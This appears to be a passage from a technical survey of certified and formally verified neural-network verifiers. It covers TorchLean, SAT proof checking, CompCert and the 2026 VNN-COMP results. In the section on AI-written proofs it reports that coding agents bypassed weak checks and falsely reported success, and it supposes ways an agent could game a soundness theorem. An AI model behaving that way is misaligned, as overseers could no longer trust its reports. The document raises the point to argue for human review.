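George and colleagues label each part of TorchLean "proved", "checked" or "boundary". "Proved" means there is a Lean theorem about the part. "Checked" means a Lean program recomputes or validates some data. "Boundary" means TorchLean relies on outside software under a stated assumption.

TorchLean keeps the meaning of the network and the bounding rules inside Lean, and leaves the search for good bounds to outside solvers. It doesn't yet have a Lean implementation of the full α,β-CROWN method, which tunes slopes and uses branch-and-bound search. George and colleagues call this "ongoing work" and for now treat α,β-CROWN as an untrusted source of certificates.

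| Part | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Proved | Supported operations only |
| Linear bounds | Proved for some operations | Others use looser bounds or have no proof |
| Translation of TorchLean programs | Proved for a restricted class | Not proved for arbitrary programs |
| Node-by-node certificates | Checked, using rules with soundness theorems | Comparison allows a tolerance |
| Split certificates from α,β-CROWN | Structure checked | Solver trusted for the bounds |
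| Import from other frameworks | Structure and types checked | Match with the original model trusted |
| GPU kernels | Trusted | Tested against their specifications |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Software model proved | Match with the hardware trusted |

A "checked" result is also not always a theorem about a particular network. According to the overview page, running a checker shows only that the checker accepted the certificate. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem, with all its assumptions met. That guarantee becomes a Lean proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that the checker accepted the certificate.

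A simpler certificate in the guide has a complete check theorem. WildDet3D, a vision model, finds an object in a photo and outputs a three-dimensional box around it, a flat box in the image, and a camera matrix, which defines how points in space project onto the image. Lean uses the matrix to project the three-dimensional box and checks that it lies in front of the camera and within the image. The theorem states that every accepted certificate meets these conditions, but not that the object is there.

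Lean's kernel can't reason about the language's built-in floating-point numbers, so TorchLean includes a slower version of 32-bit arithmetic, defined bit by bit in Lean. George and colleagues prove that its basic operations return the exact result rounded to 32 bits, as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined. The project has since adopted a library, FloatLib, that can prove rounding-error bounds for an operation from its code. None of this proves that a particular processor or GPU follows this definition of arithmetic.

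### What the experiments measured

The smallest robustness experiment uses a digit classifier with 64 inputs, 10 outputs, no hidden layers, and 650 weights and biases in total. The classifier labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and Lean certified 318 as robust for ε = 0.02. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The experiment tests the path from certificate to answer more than the bounding method, because the exact worst-case margin of a linear classifier can be computed with a single sum.

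The other experiment uses 30 queries from the competition's MNIST-FC benchmark, whose networks have 256 neurons in each hidden layer. An earlier section reported how many queries IBP and linear relaxation proved in Lean. The full table adds running times, presumably for all 30 queries together, and the results of α-CROWN outside Lean:

| Where it ran | Method | Safe answers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
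| Lean | IBP | 0 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds, backward from the property | 6 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | The same, with imported α slopes | 6 | 14.21 s |
| Outside, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 s |
| Outside, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 s |

Importing the tuned slopes saved time but proved no further queries. George and colleagues suggest that proving more queries safe would require tighter bounds on the hidden neurons, or splitting. TorchLean's linear rules take the range of each ReLU's input from IBP, and a wide range raises the upper line. At z = 0, the line is at 0.5 if the range is [−1, 1] and at 1.5 if it is [−3, 3]. Tuning α cannot correct this because α affects only the lower line.

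At least seven of the outside solver's safe answers therefore have no Lean check. George and colleagues describe the six Lean answers as "Lean-verified", but the runs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so those answers also depend on arithmetic that the kernel can't check.

George and colleagues recommend native propagation for "demo-scale graphs" but don't say at how many neurons it becomes impractical. Loose bounds, more than speed, left most of the MNIST-FC queries undecided. If the times are totals, Lean took less than a second per query.

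Speed is a much bigger problem with the bit-level arithmetic. George and colleagues tested it on a neural controller by searching for inputs that broke a stability condition. With a network width of 100, ten candidate inputs and one search step, Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The experiment timed a search, so the ratio for bound propagation may differ. At the same ratio, a propagation that takes one second with ordinary arithmetic would take about 22 hours.

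An outside certificate doesn't remove this limit, because Lean still has to recompute the bounds at every node. The certificate saves only the work of finding good slopes and splits.

### Smaller proofs and exact certificates

LeanCert, the Lean library that proves interval bounds, avoids several of TorchLean's assumptions by handling much simpler cases. LeanCert's example network has two inputs, both between 0.4 and 0.6, and computes

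h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂).

Interval arithmetic puts h₁ between 0 and 0.2 and h₂ between 0.8 and 1.2, so y lies between 0.8 and 1.4, though its true maximum is 1.2. The result is a Lean theorem that y stays within the computed interval for all real inputs in the region. The developers wrote the weights directly into the Lean file, so there is no import step to trust. The interval arithmetic doesn't use hardware floating-point numbers, and the theorem accounts for its rounding.

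A comment in the file describes the output as 2x₁, which is wrong when x₂ is larger than x₁. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which is about the weights.

LeanCert now also combines proofs with untrusted search. Its current version, which proves many kinds of numerical statements, lets any program propose a certificate. LeanCert then checks the certificate with a checker that has been proved sound. This check uses compiled code by default, or only Lean's kernel if the user asks.

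alabsystems' *ny*, an early-stage verifier written in Rust, combines the two routes differently. It searches with fast floating-point arithmetic. If it finds a proof for a suitable network, it recomputes the linear bounds with exact fractions and writes a Farkas certificate for a separate checker. Lean proofs cover the lemmas behind the certificate. Exact fractions remove the need for a tolerance like TorchLean's.

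The example network for ny also computes |x| on [−1, 1], and its certificate proves that the output is below 2. ny can write certificates only for fully connected ReLU networks without branches and with up to 8,192 hidden neurons. In competition mode, it doesn't write them, so that it can settle more queries.

The developers have also used ny to certify five of nine control systems as safe for an unlimited number of steps. For each system, ny answers a query about a single step, and a machine-checked induction theorem extends the answer to all later steps. The final result still depends on ny's one-step answer being correct.

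## SAT solvers and compilers, where both routes have a longer record

Both routes are older than neural network verification. For SAT solvers, researchers have developed certificates, formally verified checkers and a fully verified solver, and have used them on the same kinds of problems. The C compiler CompCert combines the two routes.

### The case for checking answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, a witness that the user can check to confirm the output is correct. Its first example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes can be colored red and green so that every edge joins a red node to a green one. An ordinary program answers only "yes" or "no", while a certifying program also returns the coloring with a "yes" and a cycle with an odd number of edges with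 a "no". Colors have to alternate around a cycle, so an odd cycle has no valid coloring. The user can confirm a "no" without knowing that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle, just as a checker of Farkas certificates needs only the easy direction of the lemma.

McConnell and colleagues argue that writing certifying algorithms is more practical than proving programs correct. A correct algorithm can have a faulty implementation, and a complete proof would also have to cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Ordinary testing works only on inputs whose answers people already know. With witnesses, every run is a test, and the user of a correct program never has a reason to doubt it. Two of the researchers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, adopted the approach after finding a bug in the planarity test of LEDA, their library of algorithms. By 2010 the group knew of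 more than 100 certifying algorithms.

Every deterministic program provably has a version that is certifying in a weak sense and about as fast. The construction needs a formal correctness proof of the program, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to avoid writing one.

Mehlhorn later worked on formal verification too. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* describes formal proofs of checkers and then a largely finished Isabelle proof of an algorithm for maximum matching, the problem of pairing up as many connected nodes of a graph as possible.

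### Checking a SAT solver's proof

A SAT solver receives a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and looks for true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. It learns a new clause from each dead end. If it learns the empty clause, which no values can satisfy, the original clauses are unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the learned clauses form the proof.

To check a learned clause, a checker assumes that the clause is false and follows the forced consequences until another clause fails. For example, a solver might learn the clause "x" from the four clauses x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, and the second clause fails. Once "x" is added, the third clause forces y to be true, and the fourth fails, so the four clauses can't all be satisfied. The DRAT format lists the learned clauses but not the earlier clauses that justify each one, so the checker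 has to search for them. LRAT lists them in the order the checker needs. An unproved program can convert DRAT to LRAT without enlarging the trusted base, because a proved checker then checks the result. GRAT uses a similar two-step process with its own format.

cake_lpr, a checker proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4, reads LRAT and a more powerful extension of it. Its developers compiled it with the CakeML compiler, which has a correctness proof of its own, so the theorem covers the machine code. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, tested it on 102 UNSAT answers from the solver CaDiCaL. The unproved converter ran out of time on five, and cake_lpr accepted the other 97. GRAT accepted 100 and was about 3.5 times as fast on average, counting solving, conversion and checking, though its converter used eight processor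 threads.

Most of the conversion work disappears if the solver writes LRAT itself. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) added this to CaDiCaL, which slowed it by about 5%. A checker can then read the proof while the solver is still running. Lammich, in *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking*, built such a checker in Isabelle and compared it with cake_lpr on 151 problems from the 2022 SAT Competition:

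| | Lammich's checker | cake_lpr |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs accepted | 151 | 138 |
| Checker's computing time, relative to the solver's | 6% | 61% |
| Extra waiting time, compared with solving without a proof | 10% | 43% |

The times are averages over the accepted proofs. cake_lpr ran out of memory on six problems, failed to read six and timed out on one. Lammich's checker was also slightly faster than lrat-trim, a highly optimized but unverified checker, so verifying a checker doesn't have to make it slow. Lammich spent about 40 hours on prototypes in C++ and another 200 on the verified version.

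### What it took to prove a solver

IsaSAT is a SAT solver proved correct in Isabelle. Its theorem covers both answers and also guarantees that the solver stops, except that the current version may answer "unknown" if its arrays would become too large. Fleury and Lammich (2023), in *A more Pragmatic CDCL for IsaSAT and targetting LLVM*, ran three versions on the 400 problems of the 2022 competition, along with CreuSAT, another solver with a correctness proof:

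| Solver | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| CreuSAT | 37 |
| IsaSAT, compiled from Standard ML | 40 |
| IsaSAT, first version compiled through LLVM | 98 |
| IsaSAT, with simplification and better heuristics | 166 |

*The Results of SAT Competition 2022* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2022) reports that the competition's winner, an unproved solver, solved 290. Both solvers had a time limit of 5,000 seconds, but they ran on different machines, so the comparison is approximate.

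The increase from 40 to 98 came mainly from better code generation. Isabelle had been exporting IsaSAT to Standard ML, a functional language, and that version ran out of memory on 335 problems. The developers reduced the number to 23 by switching to LLVM, a lower-level language used by many compilers, but they had to rework much of the development.

The later gain came partly from inprocessing, which simplifies the clauses between periods of search. For example, "x or y" makes "x or y or z" redundant. Every competition winner since 2013 had used inprocessing, but IsaSAT's original theory did not cover it. Fleury and Lammich extended the theory with general rules for learning and discarding clauses, and proved that the code followed them. Heuristics that only guide the search, such as how often to restart, did not require changing these rules.

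IsaSAT still lacks variable elimination, a major technique in other solvers. Eliminating a variable changes the formula's solutions, so a solver that finds a solution to the simplified formula has to convert it into one for the original. The theory behind IsaSAT can't yet express this step. CreuSAT's developer avoided some of this proof work by proving only that UNSAT answers are correct, since anyone can test a proposed solution.

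IsaSAT has about 200,000 lines of proofs, and Isabelle takes nearly two hours to check the files. The proofs don't cover speed. At one point the developers accidentally swapped the code that marks clauses for removal with the code that physically deletes them. The solver was still correct but did far too much deletion, and nobody noticed at first because the printed statistics were swapped as well.

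IsaSAT has beaten unverified solvers once, in a race at the 2021 EDA Challenge with a 200-second limit. University of Twente (2021) called this the first such win for a formally verified solver. IsaSAT came last in the 2022 SAT Competition, which allowed 5,000 seconds per problem. *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* (Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of IsaSAT submitted in 2025 was essentially the one from 2024. The team had worked on CaDiCaL instead.

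Fleury and Lammich give two reasons to prove the solver correct anyway in their talk on this work, *Porting IsaSAT to LLVM (and Inprocessing)*. Users don't have to check a proof for every formula, and current proof formats can't express every technique.

### How competitions came to require proofs

The organizers of the SAT Competition introduced proof requirements gradually. In the sequential UNSAT tracks of SAT Competition (2013), an UNSAT answer counted only if its proof passed a check, but a rejected proof didn't disqualify the solver. SAT Competition (2020) required proofs from every entrant in the Main track. The organizers announced in 2022 that checkers would have to be formally verified from 2023, and that a wrong proof would disqualify a solver even if its answer was correct.

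These rules kept out some good techniques for a time. In 2016, a solver that exploited symmetries in the formula couldn't produce proofs, so it entered only the No-Limits track, where proofs were optional. DRAT could already express symmetry breaking, but the solver didn't support it. *SAT Competition 2016* (Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo, 2017) reports that the solver won that track with 178 problems solved, against 162 for the runner-up. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, reports that the 2026 winner of the Main track, where proofs are compulsory, combined the solver Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool called Satsuma.

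Parallel solvers were exempt for longer, and in 2022 the organizers noted correctness problems with them. In the 2024 Main track, by contrast, the checkers found no wrong certificates, though they ran out of time on 44 proofs (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*). In 2025 the organizers still gave the checking tools 45,000 seconds, compared with 5,000 for the solver (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

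### Proved and validated passes in CompCert

A compiler translates a program in many steps, called passes, and an error in any of them can change what the program does. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote the CompCert compiler in Rocq, then called Coq, and proved that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports about 42,000 lines of Rocq and three person-years of work. Programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimization level.

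CompCert's developers proved the translation correct for most passes. Register allocation is an exception. This pass assigns variables to the processor's few registers and leaves the rest in memory. Finding the best assignment is a hard search problem, so compilers use heuristics that their developers keep adjusting. CompCert runs an unproved allocator and checks its result with a validator that has been proved correct.

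Rideau and Leroy (2010), in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, describe a validator that works backward through the code. Suppose the program computes b = 2a and then c = a + b, with a in register r₁. The allocator puts b in r₂ and c in r₁:

r₂ := 2r₁, then r₁ := r₁ + r₂.

At the end, r₁ must hold c, so just before the addition r₁ must hold a and r₂ must hold b. The first instruction puts b in r₂ and doesn't change r₁, so the only remaining requirement is that r₁ holds a at the start, which it does. If the allocator had put b in r₁ as well, r₁ would have to hold both a and b before the addition, and the validator would reject the code, which would compute 4a instead of 3a. After a rejection, CompCert stops with an error instead of producing a faulty program.

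The validator doesn't depend on how the register allocator makes its choices, so developers can replace the heuristic without changing the proof. Blazy, Robillard and Appel proved a widely used heuristic correct in 2010 and integrated it into CompCert. But CompCert releases since 2013 have used an unproved allocator with a validator. This design also allows a variable to move between registers and memory during its lifetime.

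A validator is less useful for a pass such as constant propagation, which replaces an expression with its value when the compiler can compute that value in advance. The pass involves little search, and a validator would have to repeat most of the analysis. The Dafny robustness certifier is a similar case.

Outside testing supports CompCert's guarantee. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent about six CPU-years running randomly generated programs through CompCert. They found errors in parts the proof didn't cover, but no optimizer bugs of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

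### What carries over to network verifiers

Linear programming makes certificates easier to produce. McConnell and colleagues list linear programming duality among the general techniques for building certifying algorithms, and Farkas multipliers are one example. They give a leaf of a branch-and-bound tree a short certificate, whereas a SAT solver may need a long chain of learned clauses for a comparable case.

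An APTP log lists only the closed cases, so like a DRAT proof it leaves most of the computation to the checker. As in the conversion from DRAT to LRAT, an unproved program could expand the log into a full tree, adding any missing splits and computing exact multipliers for each leaf. A proved checker could then read the tree, and Gurobi would no longer be in the trusted base. But the conversion could take as long as solving the query, as it typically does for SAT, so it would be better for the verifier to save the multipliers it has already computed.

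Floating-point arithmetic is a stronger reason to doubt that the precedent applies to neural networks. A SAT checker only has to track whether each variable is true, false or undecided, while a network checker has to add up long lists of fractions, so it may not match the low overhead of Lammich's checker. CompCert doesn't show how to handle this either, because a compiler has to preserve each floating-point operation, but a verifier also has to bound the rounding errors that build up.

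Rounding also makes the SAT Competition's current penalty unsuitable for network verification. In SAT, a wrong proof points to a bug, but in Marabou's 2022 experiment the checker rejected 77 leaves even though the answers were correct. A network verification competition that required certificates would do better to count a query as unsolved when its certificate is rejected, as the SAT organizers did at first.

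Running cases in parallel need not make a solver's results much harder to check, provided the cases are independent. Tan and colleagues checked a mathematical proof that a solver had split into more than 5,000 parts. Checking took 3,872 seconds on one processor thread and 60 seconds on 128. Solvers that exchange learned clauses are harder to check, and the first verified checker that keeps pace with a distributed solver of this kind appeared only in 2026, according to SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026).

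To produce certificates, a verifier that closed 10,000 cases in one GPU batch, with 5,000 single-precision multipliers per case, would have to copy 200 MB off the GPU for that batch alone. Proving the verifier correct would avoid the copying, but IsaSAT's proof covers its compiled code only because Isabelle has a model of LLVM. A verified GPU program would need a similar model of the GPU, including how it rounds.

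A verified verifier for neural networks could avoid part of IsaSAT's difficulty with variable elimination. The verifier's theorem covers only "safe" answers, so its developers would have to prove only that each simplification keeps every counterexample. They would not have to verify the code that translates a counterexample back to the original network.

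## Whether a competition verifier could be proved correct

The SAT Competition requires proofs of UNSAT answers, but VNN-COMP, its counterpart for neural networks, does not require evidence for safe answers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN won and a newcomer called vibecheck came second. Both are much larger and faster than any verifier with a correctness proof, so they are a good test of the claim that proving a mature verifier correct is infeasible.

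### α,β-CROWN and vibecheck

A team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops α,β-CROWN. It combines methods that Zhang and various colleagues have published since 2018:

| Year | Part | What it adds | What a soundness proof would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CROWN | Linear bounds, worked out backward through the network | Each bounding rule and the backward pass are sound |
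| 2020 | auto_LiRPA | The same bounds for many kinds of network, on a GPU | The array code follows the rules |
| 2021 | α-CROWN | Slopes tuned by gradient ascent | The final slopes are in the permitted range |
| 2021 | β-CROWN | Split constraints used in the bounds | The multipliers are non-negative and the cases cover everything |
| 2022 | GCP-CROWN | Cutting planes used in the bounds | Each cut keeps every real behavior |
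| 2024 | GenBaB | Splits on functions other than ReLU | The pieces cover the range and have true bounds |
| 2024 | BICCOS | Cuts derived during branch-and-bound | The derivation is valid |
| 2025 | Clip-and-Verify | Removal of parts of a case | The removed parts contain no counterexample |

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also write the query as a mixed-integer program and pass it to the optimizer Gurobi.

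To see how Clip-and-Verify works, suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier has proved that the output's safety margin is at least 4x − 1. A counterexample needs a margin of 0 or less, so its x can be at most 0.25. The verifier can discard the rest of the range and compute tighter bounds on what remains. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's report that the technique more than halved both problem size and running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

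Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from plain-language instructions, usually with little line-by-line review. It combines several existing methods, including tuned slopes in the style of α-CROWN and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new.

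| | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| Score, regular track | 2,344.0 | 2,278.6 |
| Score, extended track | 600.0 | 574.0 |
| Queries settled, out of 3,373 | 3,164 | 3,108 |
| Safe answers | 1,982 | 1,947 |
| Counterexamples | 1,182 | 1,161 |
| Errors | 1 | 0 |

The last four rows cover the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. vibecheck got full marks on 15 of them and α,β-CROWN on 21. Wehbe, Bak and another colleague also entered nnenum, Bak's older verifier, which came 11th with 489.3 points.

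vibecheck's clean record is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence of soundness. The organizers can penalize a wrong safe answer only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On the hardest queries, often no tool does.

### Which errors certificates could have caught

Ladner and colleagues report 1,135 errors in the regular track. This count combines wrong "safe" answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, but certificates address only the wrong "safe" answers.

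The results for individual benchmarks help distinguish the two kinds of error. An error on a safe query must be a faulty counterexample, while an error on a violated query could be either a faulty counterexample or a false claim of safety.

| Tool | Errors | Probable kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Nearly all faulty counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Could be either |
| nnenum | 58 | Could be either |
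| SuperSimple | 14 | Could be either |
| Act | 10 | At least two faulty counterexamples, the rest could be either |
| SobolBox | 2 | Wrong safe answers |
| CORA | 1 | Could be either |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Faulty counterexample |

Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation, since Agate got no credit for any counterexample in the track. On the sentence classifiers it made 661 errors, close to the 662 violated queries that other tools found there. At least 14 of its errors were on queries that α,β-CROWN had proved safe, so they can't have been incorrect "safe" answers. These include its one error on a benchmark of networks for computer systems, where α,β-CROWN answered "safe" on all 194 queries.

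α,β-CROWN's error came on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to test verifiers with networks that contain hidden counterexamples. The results give the correct answer to that query as unknown. Had α,β-CROWN answered "safe", its answer would have stood, because nobody produced a valid counterexample. It must therefore have submitted a counterexample that failed the organizers' test. The mistake was expensive. If α,β-CROWN had answered "unknown" instead, its lead over vibecheck would have been about 93 points, not 65.

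NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on the sentence classifiers and eight on SoundnessBench. All eight were on violated queries, and the totals imply that at least 58 of the 86 were too. Faulty counterexamples may explain many of these errors. The competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT for 2025 and 2026, but in 2026 the organizers stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the input region. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth. It can already log proofs, so its developers could check any safe answers among the 94 errors.

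SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then answers "safe" if the bounds from auto_LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN also uses, are good enough. A wrong "safe" answer from SuperSimple could therefore come from a bug that affects both verifiers or from a mistake in how SuperSimple uses the library. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors were on a benchmark of logic problems written as ReLU networks, where α,β-CROWN answered all 100 queries correctly.

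The tools other than Agate and α,β-CROWN made 179 errors. Act made three of these on ACAS Xu, but it got credit for 46 of the 47 violated queries there, so at least two of the three were faulty counterexamples. At most 177 of the errors could therefore be wrong safe answers. The 13 tools received credit for 13,202 safe answers in the regular track, so these errors amount to at most a little over 1% of that total.

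The credited answers are a bigger concern than the known errors. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and answers "safe" if none of them breaks the property. It received credit for 204 of these answers, which its developer, Sarthak Das, describes as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image generators, it got credit for nine, while α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved eight.

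Act's results on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to judge. Act answered "safe" on all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 answers counted as correct, and they may well be. Because the best tool on each benchmark sets the scale, Act's answers also lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, its largest loss on any benchmark. Certificates would have shown whether Act had proved more than the winner.

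### The argument that direct verification is infeasible

Desmartin et al. and Komendantskaya judge verifying Marabou directly "close to infeasible" because of its complexity. They support checking its proofs instead, citing the developers of SMT solvers, who chose this approach when they faced the same problem.

Neither paper estimates how much work a direct proof would take. The SMT precedent shows that certificates are practical, but not that a direct proof is impossible. IsaSAT and CompCert are both large programs with correctness proofs.

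The conclusion is right for α,β-CROWN as it stands, but the main obstacle is the software it depends on, not its size. α,β-CROWN uses PyTorch, Nvidia's CUDA software and, for some benchmarks, Gurobi. Gurobi's source code is not public, so the α,β-CROWN team can't prove it correct. They would have to replace Gurobi or check its answers, and checking its answers would mean using certificates for at least part of the verifier.

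The argument is weaker for a new verifier designed to be proved correct. Much of the code in a competition tool, such as the gradient ascent that tunes the slopes, only guides the search and needs no proof. The proof has to cover the bounding rules, the list of cases, the cuts and the code that reads the network and property. That is still a lot of work, but much less than proving the whole library correct.

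Simpler tools in the 2026 competition give a rough idea of how well such a verifier might do:

| Tool | Main proof method | Safe answers | Share of α,β-CROWN's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 254 | 13% |
| SuperSimple | Linear relaxation with tuned slopes, no splitting | 544 | 27% |
| Bright | Linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, ReLU networks only | 1,026 | 52% |
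| α,β-CROWN | All the parts listed above | 1,982 | 100% |

The comparison is approximate. The tools support different kinds of network, Agate and Bright are unfinished, and none of the simpler tools has a correctness proof. Still, the comparison suggests that a verified tool with basic branch-and-bound could settle about half as many safe queries as the winner. TorchLean, ProveSound and the Imandra checker together already contain machine-checked proofs of most of the mathematics such a tool needs, but no single program combines these proofs.

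The other half would be harder to reach because the leading tools keep changing. The α,β-CROWN table lists eight parts from eight years, and most involve a new kind of reasoning, not just a better heuristic. IsaSAT is a verified SAT solver, and its developers had to extend their theory to cover inprocessing, which every winning solver had adopted years earlier. vibecheck shows that a new tool can now reach the top in two months, so a proof about last year's leader might be out of date before its authors finished it.

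### What AI-written proofs have achieved

The judgment that direct verification is infeasible assumes that people write the proofs. AI agents have since written and verified a large body of security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic prover called GNATprove. The software includes classical and post-quantum cryptography, two protocols for encrypted connections (TLS 1.3 and IKEv2), code for the certificates that identify websites, and a messaging client. It runs without an operating system.

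GNATprove proved 49,280 conditions about this code. Comparable verification by hand takes roughly 20 to 40 times as much work as supervising the agents did. If the same ratio held for a neural network verifier, a proof that would take a person three years could take one to two months of supervision.

That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the agents proved full functional correctness only for selected cryptographic routines. For the rest, they proved that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. A neural network verifier needs the stronger proof. For instance, the tie-handling bug in the robustness library gloro made it certify outputs that weren't robust, without ever causing a crash.

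GNATprove also missed some defects, which people found by reviewing the specifications, running tests with known answers, or connecting the software to other implementations. Similar methods exist for neural network verifiers. SoundnessBench provides queries with known counterexamples, and the competition compares tools with one another. Act has a built-in check that runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the results lie within the bounds it has computed.

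When the checks were weak, the agents tried to bypass them and reported success. An agent that had to prove a verifier sound could take similar shortcuts. It could define the network without its last layer, or write a verifier that never returns "safe" and so satisfies the soundness theorem trivially. The prover would accept both. People would therefore have to review the theorem, the definitions it relies on and the results on real queries, but not the proof itself, which is usually far longer.

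### Numerical code on a GPU

Cryptographic code is in some ways easier to prove correct than a neural network verifier. It mostly uses whole numbers, so a correct program has one exact answer, and standards bodies publish test cases. A verifier adds up thousands of rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order in which the GPU adds them.

Murray's Rocq proof about Lipschitz bounds is the closest example of AI-assisted proof for this kind of arithmetic. It shows that AI can help with proofs about rounding error, but not that AI can verify the numerical code of a competition tool, because it doesn't cover the Python program that computes the bounds.

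Tools that check floating-point code directly have mostly worked with simpler programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 912 verification problems about neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and evaluates eight software verifiers on it. All the programs are in plain C, where the source code largely determines the order of the additions, whereas in α,β-CROWN that order depends on PyTorch and CUDA.

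PyRAT's developers also treat CPUs and GPUs differently. In 2025 they claimed that PyRAT was sound for floating-point arithmetic and entered it on a machine without a GPU. In 2026 they entered it on a GPU machine and claimed floating-point soundness only "on CPU". PyRAT finished third in both years.

A developer could avoid proving the GPU code correct by using the GPU only to search. A CPU program that has been proved correct would then recompute the final bounds for each case, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Tuning the slopes takes many passes through the network, but the final check takes only one. Users would get a verified verifier that works internally as a certifying one, with the slopes and the list of cases as the certificate.

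### Keeping up with changes

Either route needs new work when the solver changes. This table compares them on the kinds of change that the leading tools have gone through:

| Change | Verified verifier | Certifying verifier |
|---|---|---|
| New heuristic for choosing splits | Nothing, if the proof treats the choice as arbitrary | Nothing |
| Clip-and-Verify | Prove the method and the code that applies it | Log the multipliers |
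| New method for finding cuts | Prove that every cut it finds is valid | Log a proof of each cut |
| New activation function | Prove the bounding rule and its code | Prove a new checker rule and log its use |
| New property format | Restate the theorem and adapt the parser | Restate the checker's theorem and adapt the parser |
| New GPU library | Extend the proof or trust the library | Nothing |
| Complete rewrite | Redo most of the proof about the code | Add logging and keep the checker |

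Clip-and-Verify shows the difference. In the example above, the margin is at least 4x − 1, and a counterexample needs a margin of at most 0. Adding these inequalities and multiplying by 1/4 gives x ≤ 0.25. A checker that already accepts sums of linear inequalities needs no new rule for this. The developers of a verified verifier would have to prove that their code correctly computes the new limit for thousands of cases at once.

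New activation functions narrow the difference in proof work between the two approaches. If a network uses the sine function, someone has to prove a bounding rule for sine whether the verifier is certifying or formally verified. The certifying verifier's developers avoid only having to prove that their solver applies the rule correctly.

Changes to the property format affect verified verifiers and verified checkers about equally. The 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, which allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. A correctness theorem for one network and one set of linear conditions doesn't cover such properties.

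Checkers have also fallen behind in practice. Marabou's list of ReLU rules grew from five to eight, and the published Imandra theorem covers none of them. But an outdated checker does less harm than an outdated proof. A certifying verifier can use a new technique immediately and return some safe answers without certificates until the checker supports it. The developers of a verified verifier must leave the technique out until they have proved it correct, or give up the guarantee for runs that use it.

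In the 2026 competition, participants proposed benchmarks from April to June, and tools were due by mid-July. A team with a verified verifier would have had only weeks to extend its correctness proof to any new type of layer.

AI agents could speed up this work considerably. They are well suited to repairing proofs, because the theorem stays the same and the prover rejects every failed attempt. They could also repair proofs that break when only the tools have changed, as happened to the Isabelle network library after a compiler update. But agents also speed up changes to solvers, which creates more proofs to repair. For a certifying verifier, agents can write the logging code, and mistakes in that code are harmless because the checker rejects faulty certificates. AI therefore reduces the work on both routes, but it helps a verified verifier more, since proofs take most of the effort there.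 The extra proofs about the solver's code would still be needed.

### Requiring proofs in the competition

Ladner and colleagues name proofs of UNSAT answers as a "longer term goal" for VNN-COMP, citing the growing research on proof generation, but they don't give a date. They also suggest evaluating soundness more rigorously and scoring benchmarks such as SoundnessBench against known answers, so that a wrong "safe" answer would count as an error even if no tool found the counterexample.

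Existing proof formats couldn't support such a requirement for all the benchmarks. At least nine of the 24 regular-track benchmarks include networks with features such as sigmoid, softmax or sign functions, or connections that skip layers. Marabou's proofs, APTPchecker or both can't yet handle these. α,β-CROWN gave 781 of its 1,982 safe answers (about 39%) on those nine benchmarks, so a strict rule would put those answers at risk. The organizers could begin with the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, where certificates already work.

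Some methods would need a different kind of certificate. NNV and its successor n2v include a technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which Farkas multipliers cannot justify. Komendantskaya expects proof certificates for probabilistic verifiers to require formal libraries of probability and measure theory.

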